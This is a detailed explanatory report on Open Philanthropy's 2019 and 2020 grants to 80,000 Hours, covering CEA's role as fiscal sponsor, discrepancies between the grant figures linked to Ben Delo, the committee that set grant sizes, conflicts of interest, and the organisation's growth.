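# Open Philanthropy's 2019 and 2020 grants to 80,000 Hours through the Centre for Effective Altruism

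## How 80,000 Hours was housed in the Centre for Effective Altruism and how grants reached it

In February 2019 the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $4,795,803 to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives free advice to people who want to do good with their careers. It recommended another $3,457,284 in February 2020. Both grants were for general support, which funds an organisation's work as a whole rather than a specific activity.

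80,000 Hours is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good, and then try to do it. In 2019 its staff researched careers and global problems, ran a podcast and a job board, and advised people one on one. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2019)* (2019), a short public record of the first grant, describes the organisation's audience as talented graduates aged 20 to 40. 80,000 Hours' priority careers included AI policy and technical research on making advanced AI safe.

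80,000 Hours measured its results in plan changes. It counted a plan change when its work at least partly caused someone to move to a career it judged higher in impact. Some moves matter far more than others, so up to 2018 it weighted them on a points scale called the impact-adjusted significant plan change (IASPC).

Open Philanthropy began inside the charity evaluator GiveWell and called itself the Open Philanthropy Project until about 2020. It became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to InfluenceWatch. Its main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, publishes its own records of the grants it funds.

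### One name, two organisations

In 2019 and 2020, 80,000 Hours had a chief executive, a staff and a brand, but it was not a legal entity, so it could not employ anyone, sign a lease or own a bank account in its own right. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, did these things on its behalf, a role usually called fiscal sponsor.

At the time, "Centre for Effective Altruism" (CEA) could mean either a charity or a team within it. Effective altruists in Oxford set up the charity in 2011 as a legal body to hold two organisations they were already running, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. Over the following years CEA took on conferences, an online forum and support for local groups, and people began to use its name for the staff who ran those things as well. 80,000 Hours was part of the charity but was not under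 that team, and was older than it.

The Centre for Effective Altruism had 18 full-time staff and two full-time contractors at the end of 2019, according to its review of that year. Max Dalton became its executive director in October 2019.

The Centre for Effective Altruism was two charities, one British and one American, which both later took the name Effective Ventures. Effective Ventures' page *EV’s Structure and Charitable Status* lists the British charity as number 1149828 (company number 07962181) and the American one under tax number (EIN) 47-1988398. There were two because, as Effective Ventures explained in early 2023, countries generally give charity tax relief only to charities established there. For example, a British taxpayer who wants Gift Aid, the relief on donations, has to give to a British charity.

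Documents from the period support the legal position. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023), the American charity's tax return for 2019, describes 80,000 Hours as "a sub-organization within CEA" and lists Benjamin Todd as "CEO of the 80,000 Hours project" in the same table as the charity's directors and officers. In its 2019 review, the Centre for Effective Altruism said that one operations team served both the CEA team and 80,000 Hours, handling accounting, financial planning, grant processing, and legal and immigration compliance.

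80,000 Hours shared an operations team with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), but its leaders answered to the charity's board rather than to Dalton. The clearest statement of this is in CEA's announcement *Giving What We Can and EA Funds now operate independently*. By the end of 2020, those two projects had left the executive director's supervision but kept CEA's operational support and its board's oversight, and the announcement compared their new position to that of 80,000 Hours.

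### The path of a grant

A grant started as a recommendation from Open Philanthropy to its funders, who owned the money. Open Philanthropy investigated and settled on an amount, which for the 2020 grant it took from the pooled judgments of a committee.

Good Ventures Foundation probably paid both grants, though the public record leaves some doubt. Good Ventures says it funds grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, and it published a record of each of these two. It put the grants it funded on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2023 at $575 million. But ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a digest of the foundation's tax filings, gives charitable disbursements of about $338 million for the year to June 2023 and $377 million for the year to June 2024. Awards and payments can fall in different years, but a gap this large suggests that some of the couple's giving goes through other entities.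 If the foundation did pay, the February 2019 grant belongs to its financial year ending June 2019 and the February 2020 grant to the year after.

A charity had to receive the money, but neither funder's entries name the legal payee. Open Philanthropy's database and Good Ventures' records, including Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2020)* (2020), list 80,000 Hours as the grantee for both grants. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2019)* (2019) records a separate grant of $2,756,250 to CEA in the same month as the first 80,000 Hours grant. Grants to one fiscal sponsor therefore appear under two names, and counting only those listed under "Centre for Effective Altruism" will understate what the charity received.

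That the CEA charity received the 80,000 Hours money is an inference, though a safe one, since 80,000 Hours had no legal existence apart from it. Whether the British or the American charity did so is much less certain. The American return for 2019 allows some narrowing:

- Good Ventures recorded three awards to 80,000 Hours and CEA that year. The third was $1,755,921 in September, which Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support and Community-Building Grants (2019)* (2019) covers. Together they come to $9,307,974. The American charity reported $8,201,061 in contributions from all its donors combined, so it cannot have booked all three in 2019.
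- It spent $947,175 on the 80,000 Hours programme. The first grant was to last two years, or about $2.4 million a year. Unless 80,000 Hours was spending far below the rate of its grant, a good part of its costs fell on the British charity.
- It did not forward the grant to Britain as a grant of its own. The largest sum it gave to any organisation in Europe was $655,552, for global development.

The likeliest reading is that the British charity received at least part of the money directly. But the first grant ran over two years, and the American charity may have booked some of it later, so the return does not exclude a payment to the American side. Nor does a further check in the same document. American public charities have to show that they do not depend too heavily on a few large donors, and the figures in that test imply that no single private donor gave the American charity more than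 about $6.4 million between 2015 and 2019. That leaves room for the whole of the first 80,000 Hours grant. (The test leaves out gifts from other public charities, so it would not catch money that came through a donor-advised fund, an account which a public charity holds for a donor.)

Whether the charity recorded the money as restricted, meaning that it could spend it only on the purpose the donor named, is also an inference. The American balance sheet has a line for net assets with donor restrictions but does not break it down by donor or project. Because the grant was general support, 80,000 Hours could spend it on any of its own work, but the charity presumably could not spend it on other projects, such as conferences.

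Open Philanthropy treated 80,000 Hours' balance as separate, although the account legally belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism. When it recommended a smaller grant in 2018, it set the amount as the lowest of three figures, one of which was the sum 80,000 Hours needed to have $3.75 million "in its bank account".

80,000 Hours' leaders decided how to spend its money, within the authority the board delegated to them, and did their own fundraising. 80,000 Hours delayed publishing its review of 2019 until some of its largest donors had responded, so that other supporters would know its funding position before it asked them for money (80,000 Hours, 2020).

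Both charities had small boards. The American charity had three voting directors at the end of 2019, and the accounts of the Centre for Effective Altruism (2021) list four British trustees for the year to June 2021, with two more joining the day after it ended. Both Open Philanthropy investigators on the 2018 grant also served on the American board, Nick Beckstead in 2019 and Nicole Ross by early 2023. The funder and fiscal sponsor were therefore not at arm's length, though this does not mean that anyone steered money improperly.

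### What hosting gained and what it cost

For an organisation the size of 80,000 Hours, the case for hosting was mostly practical. It got charitable status in Britain and the United States without registering in either, so it could take tax-deductible gifts from donors in both countries. It also got accounting, visa support and legal compliance without having to build them. These were the most visible parts of the arrangement in 2019 and 2020.

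The main drawback was shared legal risk, which became a problem when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a director of the American charity, and two serving board members, William MacAskill and Beckstead, had ties to FTX's philanthropic arm. Effective Ventures explained that the charities bore the resulting financial and legal problems because the projects "are not separate legal entities". The boards took over day-to-day management and then appointed an interim chief executive for each charity. For the British one they chose Howie Lempel, who took leave from his job as chief executive of 80,000 Hours. Brenton Mayer stood in for him there from December.

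Oversight was the other weak point, because until those appointments every project leader reported directly to the boards. A commenter under the Effective Ventures announcement estimated that there were close to a dozen such leaders, and suspected that the Charity Commission, the regulator in England and Wales, might doubt whether a board could properly supervise so many people whose actions could affect the whole charity. Effective Ventures replied that project leaders remained responsible for their own projects, while the boards were responsible for problems anywhere in the charity. This clarified who was responsible but did little to address the number of people reporting to one board.

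Commenters also asked whether pooling projects makes them too cautious. One person, giving a personal view, replied that it probably does to some extent and saw arguments both ways. A small project on its own may have too little money to be worth suing, and so may take risks at other people's expense; inside a larger charity it has more to lose. But a project that could do a great deal of good might also go badly wrong, and the people running the charity's other projects have reason to hold it back. This person did not consider caution one of the most important factors in judging the structure, which seems right for 80,000 Hours, since its main work was publishing and talking to people.

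### Renaming and separation

In September 2022 the British charity changed its name to Effective Ventures Foundation, largely to end the confusion over "CEA". The American organisation's name change was still awaiting state approval in early 2023. The CEA team kept the old name. The British charity's number stayed the same, as Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report* for the year to June 2025 confirms, and so did the American tax number. These numbers are therefore more reliable than the names for tracing a grant from 2019 or 2020.

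80,000 Hours announced in December 2023 that it would leave its parent organisation. It later reported that the separation was complete after a transition "over the past year", which implies that it finished in late 2024 or 2025. Two new British bodies took over, each with its own board. 80,000 Hours Limited, a nonprofit company, runs the website, podcast, job board and one-on-one advising. 80,000 Hours Foundation, a registered charity, handles donations and owns the intellectual property.

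## The grant records: amounts, dates and purposes

Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to 80,000 Hours between 2017 and 2020, and no more until 2022. The amounts below come from Open Philanthropy's grants database. The dates of the two smaller grants come from Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support* and *80,000 Hours — General Support (2018)*.

| Award date | Amount | Purpose given | Term given |
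|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | $1,125,000 | General support, with plans for new staff, higher salaries and marketing | None, but a substantial part was a reserve for year 2 |
| February 2018 | $510,000 | General support | None |
| February 2019 | $4,795,803 | General support | Two years |
| February 2020 | $3,457,284 | General support | None |

The four grants total $9,888,087. The 2019 and 2020 grants account for $8,253,087 of this, or about 83%. The EA Forum wiki entry *80,000 Hours* gives a similar total of over $9.8 million as of July 2022.

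The 2017 grant for "general support" was more closely specified than the later ones. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), 80,000 Hours planned to use the money to hire four junior staff (or fewer senior ones), raise salaries by about 30%, and pay for advertisements and free books. The marketing budget was $125,000 for the first year and about $375,000 for the second, and the funder would release the second year's money only if the first year went well. Neither funder published a similar budget for the 2019 or 2020 grant.

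Good Ventures lists both grants under work to grow the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy now describes the 2020 grant as support for the community of people working to reduce global catastrophic risks (worldwide dangers such as engineered pandemics). This wording is probably a later revision, since Good Ventures has nearly the same text with the older phrase. The newer label does not mean that Open Philanthropy restricted the grant to work on those risks.

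### Awards, income and the neighbouring grants

80,000 Hours spent $1.4 million in 2018. The 2019 grant from Open Philanthropy, its main funder, was more than three times that amount but covered two years, so counting it all as 2019 income would overstate the annual funding. Spread evenly, the grant comes to about 1.7 times the 2018 spending each year.

Equal halves are an assumption, but they have a parallel in Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that researches AI safety. MIRI reported that the funder was paying "the second half" of that grant in 2020.

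The term of the 2020 grant is harder to determine. Its record gives no term, but this doesn't necessarily mean the grant was for one year. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* gives no term either, and MIRI described that February 2020 grant as a two-year award.

Later events suggest that the money was meant to last, or at least that it did. Open Philanthropy made its next general support grant, of $1,250,000, in 2022 and described it as following the February 2020 support. In between, *80,000 Hours Annual Review* (Todd, 2021), a public version of a November 2020 document, set a target of $1.73 million in commitments from donors over two years, so that 80,000 Hours would not need to raise money again until December 2022.

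80,000 Hours' list of donors may also indicate when the money arrived. It gives the years in which Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) donated, which include 2019, 2020 and 2022 but not 2021. If these are years of payment, 80,000 Hours had received both grants in full by the end of 2020, and about $5.9 million arrived in that year on the equal-halves assumption. If they are years of award, the list adds no information to the table above.

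Adding in the CEA team's own grants causes a larger error. Open Philanthropy recommended two of these in 2019, totalling $4,512,171, and two more in 2020, totalling $4,146,795. Together they come to $8,658,966, slightly more than 80,000 Hours was awarded in the same period. Including them gives $16,912,053, which is the amount Open Philanthropy directed to both parts of the charity and more than double the amount for 80,000 Hours alone.

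### Two figures for the 2020 grant

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures list the same grants. Their entries for February 2019 match, but for February 2020 Open Philanthropy lists $3,457,284 and Good Ventures lists $2,893,125, which is $564,159 less. Neither organization explains the difference.

The likely cause is a funding partnership that fell through. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy announced that Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, would contribute to its grants for the long-term future, initially around $5 million a year. These grants included much of its funding for effective altruism. Effective Giving UK (later Longview Philanthropy), which advised Delo on his philanthropy, had helped set up the partnership.

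On 1 October 2020, news broke that US authorities had charged BitMEX and several people involved with it, including Delo. The next day, Wise (2020) wrote in *Charges against BitMEX and cofounders* that CEA, Effective Giving UK and 80,000 Hours had learned of the charges when the news came out. Open Philanthropy ended the partnership. It later said that it had never received money from Delo, although it had told "a few grantees" that he was partly funding them. Moskovitz and Tuna paid for those grants in the end.

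Open Philanthropy did not name the grantees, but two of them had already announced Delo's part in their funding. MIRI credited $1.46 million of its grant to him. Ought (2020), a research organisation that studies how to use machine learning for reasoning, credited $260,000 to a partnership with Effective Giving and Delo. Each sum equals the difference between the full award and the figure Good Ventures lists.

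| Grantee in 2020 | Full award | Good Ventures' figure | Gap | Gap as a share of Good Ventures' figure | Part the grantee credited to Delo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $7,703,750 | $6,243,750 | $1,460,000 | 23.4% | $1.46 million |
| Ought | $1,593,333 | $1,333,333 | $260,000 | 19.5% | $260,000 |
| CEA | $4,146,795 | $3,470,121 | $676,674 | 19.5% | No announcement found |
| 80,000 Hours | $3,457,284 | $2,893,125 | $564,159 | 19.5% | No announcement found |

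Open Philanthropy's figure for Ought is 19.5% higher than the one in Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)*. Its figures for 80,000 Hours and CEA are higher by the same proportion, to the nearest dollar; Good Ventures lists $3,470,121 for CEA. Because the percentage is unusual, the three differences almost certainly have the same cause, which Ought named. MIRI's rate was different, so Open Philanthropy evidently did not apply one percentage to everyone.

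The sizes and dates of the gaps also fit. The four gaps total $2,960,833, which is within the roughly $5 million that Delo planned to give in a year. The CEA grant of February 2019, made before the partnership, has no such gap, since Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy both list it as $2,756,250.

Delo was probably meant to pay $564,159 of the 80,000 Hours grant. This is a strong inference, but neither funder names 80,000 Hours in connection with the partnership. If the inference is right, Good Ventures never updated its entry after the plan collapsed, and Moskovitz and Tuna covered Delo's share, so the grant did not shrink. After the partnership ended, MIRI added a note saying that its own award had not shrunk.

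Open Philanthropy's $3,457,284 is therefore the better figure for what 80,000 Hours was due to receive. Using Good Ventures' figure would lower the total for 2019 and 2020 to $7,688,928.

### The fundraising targets of May 2019

The importance of these grants depends on how much 80,000 Hours was trying to raise. In a review it wrote in December 2018 and published in May 2019, 80,000 Hours gave two fundraising targets, both for a growing staff.

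80,000 Hours wanted to raise $4.7 million for 2019. Together with the cash it held and the passive income it expected, this would pay its costs that year and leave 12 months' reserves at the end, which it defined as enough cash to cover all of 2020. By the time of publication, it had raised $4.3 million, most of which it had received, and needed another $400,000.

80,000 Hours' target for the following round was about $4.1 million, which would let it finish 2020 with enough money for 2021. Donors had committed $2.7 million. 80,000 Hours put the remaining gap at $1.3 million, although the rounded figures give $1.4 million. It wanted commitments this early partly so that it could make credible multi-year promises to staff, and partly because some costs, such as office rent, ran for longer than a year.

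80,000 Hours said that a large part of the money received so far came from Open Philanthropy's grant but did not give a percentage. Suppose that the grant fell into equal yearly halves and that one half counted towards each target:

- For 2019, Open Philanthropy's $2.4 million was about 56% of the $4.3 million raised, and 51% of the full target.
- For the following round, its $2.4 million was about 89% of the $2.7 million committed, and 58% of the full target.
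- Over both rounds it supplied about 69% of the $7.0 million raised or committed. Other donors supplied the remaining $2.2 million.

The 69% figure is the same however the grant was split between these two rounds, provided that the whole grant counted towards them. The 2019 share could not have been much lower than 56%, because donors had committed only $2.7 million in total for the following round. At least $2.1 million of Open Philanthropy's grant must therefore have counted towards 2019, or about 49% of the money raised. These percentages are shares of fundraising rather than spending, because a good part of each target was for reserves.

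80,000 Hours also proposed to collect less than the full commitments if collecting them all would take its reserves above 30 months. It was concerned that it might not find enough suitable staff, or enough promising people to advise, to spend the money as fast as planned. It gave the example of $6 million in commitments, of which $1.5 million would take it over the limit, in which case it would collect 25% less. It had done something similar in 2017.

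80,000 Hours aimed for 12 months' reserves but would turn money away only above 30 months', so a donor who gave more than the target could expect it to keep the surplus for later growth. A commitment was not quite the same as a payment, which is another reason the total of the awards may differ from the income 80,000 Hours received.

### Other donors and the shortfall of 2020

Other donors gave $510,000 in 2017, and Open Philanthropy matched that sum in its 2018 grant. By May 2019 other donors were giving considerably more. 80,000 Hours named the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), the Effective Altruism Meta Fund and some individuals as donors.

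80,000 Hours' *Our donors* lists other donors too, covering everyone who has given more than £25,000 in total except those who chose to be anonymous. Luke Ding, the Laidir Foundation and the EA Infrastructure Fund all gave in 2019, and each has given between £400,000 and £1 million in total. Staff have given an amount in the same range by forgoing salary. Jaan Tallinn, the Casey and Family Foundation and BERI have each given between £100,000 and £400,000. The ranges don't show how much most donors gave in any one year, but 2019 is the only year listed for BERI, so it gave its whole contribution that year.

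Delo is also on the list. Although the plan was cancelled, he did fund 80,000 Hours separately from the partnership with Open Philanthropy, giving it between £400,000 and £1 million before 2020.

None of these donors came close to replacing Open Philanthropy. In April 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of donors' money within EA Funds, gave 80,000 Hours $100,000. Matt Wage wrote in EA Funds' *April 2020* (2020) that 80,000 Hours had missed its fundraising target and "seemed to be running out of plausible funders". The fund hoped to help fill the remaining gap.

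Wage made this remark two months after Open Philanthropy awarded $3,457,284, and did not give the target or the size of the gap. If 80,000 Hours had set the target as it did the year before, with 12 months' reserves included, it could have missed the target even with this grant and still had plenty of cash. By November, Todd expected to reach the new target of $1.73 million from money already raised and donors already in touch, and was not actively asking the public for more. The more lasting problem, which Wage pointed to, was that few other funders were both willing and large enough to make up a shortfall.

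80,000 Hours has continued to depend on Open Philanthropy. By January 2026 it had received about £45 million in total. It lists Coefficient Giving as its only donor above £20 million, and the next largest, who is anonymous, has given between £1 million and £2 million. Open Philanthropy's database lists 13 grants from 2017 to 2025, totaling $39,355,325. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about £30 million, or roughly two thirds of everything 80,000 Hours has raised, though the exchange rate moved over those years and some of the grants may not have been fully paid by January 2026. The 2019 and 2020 grants make up 21% of the dollar total. In 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $15.9 million, nearly twice those two grants combined.

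## What Open Philanthropy expected and how it set the amounts

Open Philanthropy's public records of the 2019 and 2020 grants contain no forecasts, milestones or argument for the funding. For the 2020 grant, Open Philanthropy wrote only that it saw the pros and cons much as it had in past writeups, and that a committee had set the amount. It used the same sentence for the Centre for Effective Altruism's grant that year, so the wording looks standard.

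The 2018 page is a short renewal notice, and Good Ventures' record of the 2019 grant includes no expectations. Of the past writeups, only the page on the March 2017 grant includes Open Philanthropy's case for funding 80,000 Hours, its doubts and its forecasts. That page is an imperfect guide to 2019 because 80,000 Hours had since stopped giving workshops and moved to one-on-one advice.

### The case for funding and the doubts

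Open Philanthropy (2017) based its case on changes to people's career plans, which 80,000 Hours measured in impact-adjusted significant plan change (IASPC) points. By the end of November 2016, 80,000 Hours had reported about 1,500 points since 2011, about 900 of them in 2016. It designed one point to be worth about as much as one Giving What We Can pledge, with 0.1 for smaller changes and 10 for larger ones. Its historical cost was about £472 per point.

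Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, was fairly confident that at least half of the points were meaningful and valuable. If only half were, the cost of a meaningful point would double to about £944. He would also have rated the 10s somewhat higher and the 0.1s somewhat lower. He was unsure whether new funding would be as effective as past funding, but he expected a good return.

Open Philanthropy did fairly light checking. It drew on its knowledge of the effective altruism community, several years of following 80,000 Hours, spot checks of documents that 80,000 Hours supplied, and conversations with that group's chief executive.

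Open Philanthropy's doubts were mostly about how much impact 80,000 Hours could take credit for. Some of 80,000 Hours' documents seemed "salesy" and claimed more impact than Open Philanthropy thought reasonable. They also did not separate the different ways in which 80,000 Hours influenced people. Open Philanthropy believed that a significant portion of the points came from people who would have made similar changes at around the same time anyway, through other parts of the community. Many of the biggest successes also seemed to come from networking, which it thought unlikely to scale with a larger budget.

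### How 80,000 Hours responded

80,000 Hours did not address its answers to Open Philanthropy by name, but its next two annual reviews took up all of these points.

80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) reported criticism that the organisation used "clickbaity" titles, funny images and an opinionated style to attract traffic. 80,000 Hours was unsure how much this mattered, since such titles often more than doubled Facebook traffic in tests, and traffic seemed to bring in good applicants for advice. It still decided to stop using memes, to check titles against a list of pitfalls, and to publish more advanced and balanced material.

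A year later, shortly before the February 2019 grant, Todd wrote that some outside advisers still found the promotion "salesy" and the tone too credulous at times. Most people who raised the more serious worry, that the content put readers off effective altruism, could not name specific pieces. Todd guessed that they meant older material such as the career guide, and made replacing it a priority for 2019.

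It was harder to determine how much credit 80,000 Hours deserved for each plan change. It reduced the value of each change to allow for the chance that it would have happened anyway, or a few years later. Todd said the reduction could be 80% or more, or 20% or less. In an appendix to the 2018 review, 80,000 Hours explained why this adjustment can still go wrong. Suppose one group spends 49 hours helping someone make a change worth 50 units, and another spends one hour. If the change needed both, each group can claim all 50 units, and the claims add up to twice the real value. If either group's help would have been enough, neither can claim anything. 80,000 Hours said it had not found a better system. It had begun to record negative plan changes, where it had made someone's career worse, and it planned changes to its impact evaluation in 2019.

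Readers raised a related problem in comments on *80,000 Hours annual review released*, a forum post announcing the 2017 review. One asked why 80,000 Hours counted the full value of placing someone in an effective altruism organisation, when the organisation could have hired the next best candidate. 80,000 Hours replied that these organisations were short of talent and had said in a survey that they valued extra staff highly, even after allowing for replacements. But by the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had become more sceptical of such survey estimates, which weakens its reply.

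There is a little data on networking. 80,000 Hours asked people with plan changes rated 100, its second-highest category, what had mattered most. Of the 13 answers for 2017 and 2018, five named one-on-one advising and two named online research, both of which a larger budget could expand. The other six named a conversation with someone in the community, an informal talk with staff or an event. Todd thought that existing programmes had driven about half of the ten rated-100 changes recorded in 2018. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that Open Philanthropy was roughly half right about networking.

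### The 2017 forecasts

Open Philanthropy planned to follow up on hiring, fundraising, the number of points claimed, marketing results and the quality of 80,000 Hours' writing. It also recorded five forecasts from 16 December 2016, which it called rougher than usual.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours claims at least 1,500 points in 2017 | 66% | No, on the scale then in use |
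| It claims at least 2,400 points in 2017 | 33% | No, on the scale then in use |
| It hires at least two staff in 2017 | 60% | Yes, it reported three |
| It raises at least $750,000 from other donors by 1 February 2017 | 70% | Yes, about $1 million in the year to that date |
| It raises at least $1,250,000 from other donors by 1 February 2017 | 35% | No |

Four of the five forecasts turned out the way Open Philanthropy thought more likely. The exception was the forecast of 1,500 points, which had looked reasonable because 80,000 Hours was then recording about 150 points a month, or 1,800 a year (80,000 Hours 2016). It aimed to triple its annual total in 2017, but dropped that target partway through the year to concentrate on larger plan changes.

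Whether the two forecasts about points came true depends on the scale, because 80,000 Hours later changed both its ratings and its records.

| Count for 2017 | Points | At least 1,500? | At least 2,400? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 review, original scale (0.1, 1, 10) | 1,205 | No | No |
| December 2017 review, with ratings of 100 and 1,000 added | About 2,400 | Yes | Too close to tell |
| December 2018 review, revised records | 2,211 | Yes | No |
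| December 2018 appendix, updated weightings | 3,072 | Yes | Yes |

The original scale is the fairest test, because it was in use when Open Philanthropy made the forecasts. The newer scales have some merit, since Beckstead had thought that the 10s were worth more than their rating. But most of the increase comes from one person, whose plan change 80,000 Hours rated at 1,000. Without that plan change, the revised total of 2,211 falls to about 1,300, and both forecasts fail again.

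80,000 Hours spent $11,000 on Facebook advertisements, which brought in about 3,500 newsletter subscribers, 13 applications for advice and three plan changes rated 1. It estimated that this kind of growth would cost between $400 and $6,000 per point in total, compared with less than $500 for its existing work. It decided not to expand the campaign. From January to November 2017, it spent under $20,000 on marketing, while the grant plan had allowed $125,000. Its marketing budgets for 2018 were $27,000 without expansion and $52,000 with it, so it had little use for the larger sum planned for the second year.

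### The formula for 2018

Open Philanthropy announced in 2017 how it would set the next grant. It would recommend the smallest of three sums:

- $1.25 million
- the amount that 80,000 Hours raised from other donors in 2017
- the amount that would bring its bank balance to $3.75 million.

The formula capped the grant, limited 80,000 Hours' reserves and made Open Philanthropy's contribution depend on what other donors gave. As long as the amount from other donors was the smallest of the three, Open Philanthropy matched each extra dollar they gave.

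Open Philanthropy expected a grant of between $750,000 and $1.25 million. It reported that the sum from other donors turned out to be the smallest of the limits, which set the grant at $510,000. 80,000 Hours expected to end 2017 with about $1.37 million in cash, about $2.4 million below the $3.75 million limit on its bank balance.

The figure for other donors is lower than 80,000 Hours' accounts suggest. 80,000 Hours' income from January to November 2017 was about $1.99 million, which leaves roughly $860,000 even after subtracting the whole of the 2017 grant. However, $510,000 is exactly half of the $1.02 million that 80,000 Hours aimed to raise in December 2017. It had told supporters that it expected Open Philanthropy to cover 33–50% of that target and wanted other donors to match that contribution. The most likely explanation is that Open Philanthropy counted only gifts towards that fundraising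 round.

The 2019 grant did not follow this formula. Other donors gave or committed about $2.2 million towards the two fundraising targets of May 2019, so matching them would have produced less than half the $4.8 million Open Philanthropy awarded.

### The committee

By then Open Philanthropy was trying a new method of setting grant sizes for some of the largest effective altruism grantees. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky called the method an experiment in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*. A year later, in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, he confirmed that the 2019 support for 80,000 Hours was part of that experiment.

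Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how Open Philanthropy set the amounts. A small group of staff and trusted outside advisers read material that the organisations submitted, then met to discuss it, including how much more money each organisation could use well. Each member then divided a set budget between the grantees and could save some of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the members' allocations.

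An invented example shows how this differs from a majority decision. Three members have $6 million to divide between two organisations, Alpha and Beta.

| | Alpha | Beta | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's vote | $1 million | $4 million | $1 million |
| Ben's vote | $1 million | $4 million | $1 million |
| Carla's vote | $4 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Result by majority | $1 million | $4 million | $1 million |
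| Result by averaging | $2 million | $3 million | $1 million |

Carla's enthusiasm for Alpha has no effect under majority rule, but under averaging it doubles Alpha's grant to $2 million, an amount nobody voted for. Open Philanthropy wanted one member's enthusiasm to count in this way. It practises what it calls hits-based giving, accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes, and it did not want group decisions to override individual judgement. But a member can also move the result by exaggerating. If Carla gave Alpha the whole $6 million, its grant would rise to about $2.7 million.

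Because the final amount is an average, readers also can't infer a particular view of 80,000 Hours from it. The members may have broadly agreed, or some may have wanted to give far more and others far less. Open Philanthropy did not publish the individual votes or the total budget.

Open Philanthropy made the change because, as its grantees grew, it had found it hard to judge the right size for each grant. It had particular trouble understanding each organisation well enough to provide proper oversight, given how much of their funding it supplied. It hoped that involving more people would make its judgements less idiosyncratic and make each organisation accountable to more people. But it admitted that it was not providing the accountability, oversight and vetting that it ideally wanted to. It also thought that individual donors sometimes overestimated the depth of its investigations.

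The 2019 and 2020 grants were much larger than in 2017, but Open Philanthropy did not claim to have investigated 80,000 Hours proportionally more deeply, which matters to anyone who treated the grants as a seal of approval. Its general reviews of those years did not include a later assessment that could fill this gap. Karnofsky reported that Open Philanthropy had completed one case study of the impact of its funding and had several shorter ones in progress. All were internal, in many cases because they drew on frank conversations with grantees.

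The closest substitute for milestones is the set of targets 80,000 Hours gave itself in its 2018 review. 80,000 Hours wrote the review two months before the first of the two grants and waited to hear from some of its largest donors before publishing it, so the committee probably saw the review or something like it. But Open Philanthropy did not publicly adopt the targets as conditions or forecasts.

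In February 2022, Open Philanthropy replaced the committee with two teams, one for building up work on global catastrophic risks and one for effective altruism within global health and wellbeing.

### Nick Beckstead's two roles

Beckstead was a trustee of the CEA charity while he investigated grants to 80,000 Hours. The clearest disclosure from the time is in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), which states that the investigator of a separate $2.5 million grant was one of the charity's trustees. The Centre for Effective Altruism's undated biography, *Nick Beckstead*, lists his job at Open Philanthropy and his seats on the British and American boards.

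Open Philanthropy's page on the 2017 grant to 80,000 Hours does not mention the overlap, but it may once have done so. The page dates from May 2017, when Open Philanthropy still published disclosures of relevant relationships. It stopped publishing them in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* requires investigators to disclose such relationships internally before anyone approves a grant.

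Beckstead had a conflict of interest, whatever his intentions, because a trustee has to look after the charity's interests, while a grant investigator has to be willing to recommend giving it less, or nothing. Open Philanthropy argues that its investigators often have strong connections in their fields, and that it would miss some of its best opportunities if it ruled out every such grant. There is some evidence of independence in this case. The 2017 page is openly critical of 80,000 Hours, and the 2018 formula left Beckstead and his co-investigator, Nicole Ross, little discretion over the amount.

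Open Philanthropy later published a summary of stricter rules. Investigators keep a list of their close relationships and financial interests, and its legal team can require an independent reviewer or tell an investigator to withdraw. The summary does not give the date the rules took effect, so they may not have applied to the grants of 2017 to 2020.

Averaging the committee members' votes reduced the influence of any one person. It was a weaker safeguard against shared loyalties, since Open Philanthropy described the members as "a small set of close-in people". In its description of the committee, Open Philanthropy did not name the members or say how many there were. It also did not say whether Beckstead was a member or, if he was, whether he voted on grants to a charity he helped to govern.

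## How staff, advising and the podcast grew against the plan

In December 2018, two months before the first of the two grants, 80,000 Hours had 12.6 full-time equivalent (FTE) staff, a measure in which two half-time employees count as one. It had started the year with 9.3. Ten of the 12.6 were full-time staff, and freelancers made up the rest. 80,000 Hours spent about $1.4 million in 2018, up from $753,000 in 2017.

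Over the year staff advised 217 people one on one, and another 3,800 joined a waiting list that 80,000 Hours did not actively promote. The podcast took less work than advising. Its host, Rob Wiblin, spent about two days a week on it, a producer worked two-thirds time, and they released 34 episodes. Subscribers rose from 4,000 to 15,000. The website had 1.6 million visitors, the same as the year before, but total engagement time, which includes podcast listening, rose 60%.

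### The three-year plan

Todd asked donors to fund another 5.9 full-time-equivalent staff in 2019 and 4.5 in 2020, which would have brought the team to 23. He wanted about 25 people after three years: ten on research and the website, ten advising or headhunting (finding candidates for particular vacancies), and five in operations and management.

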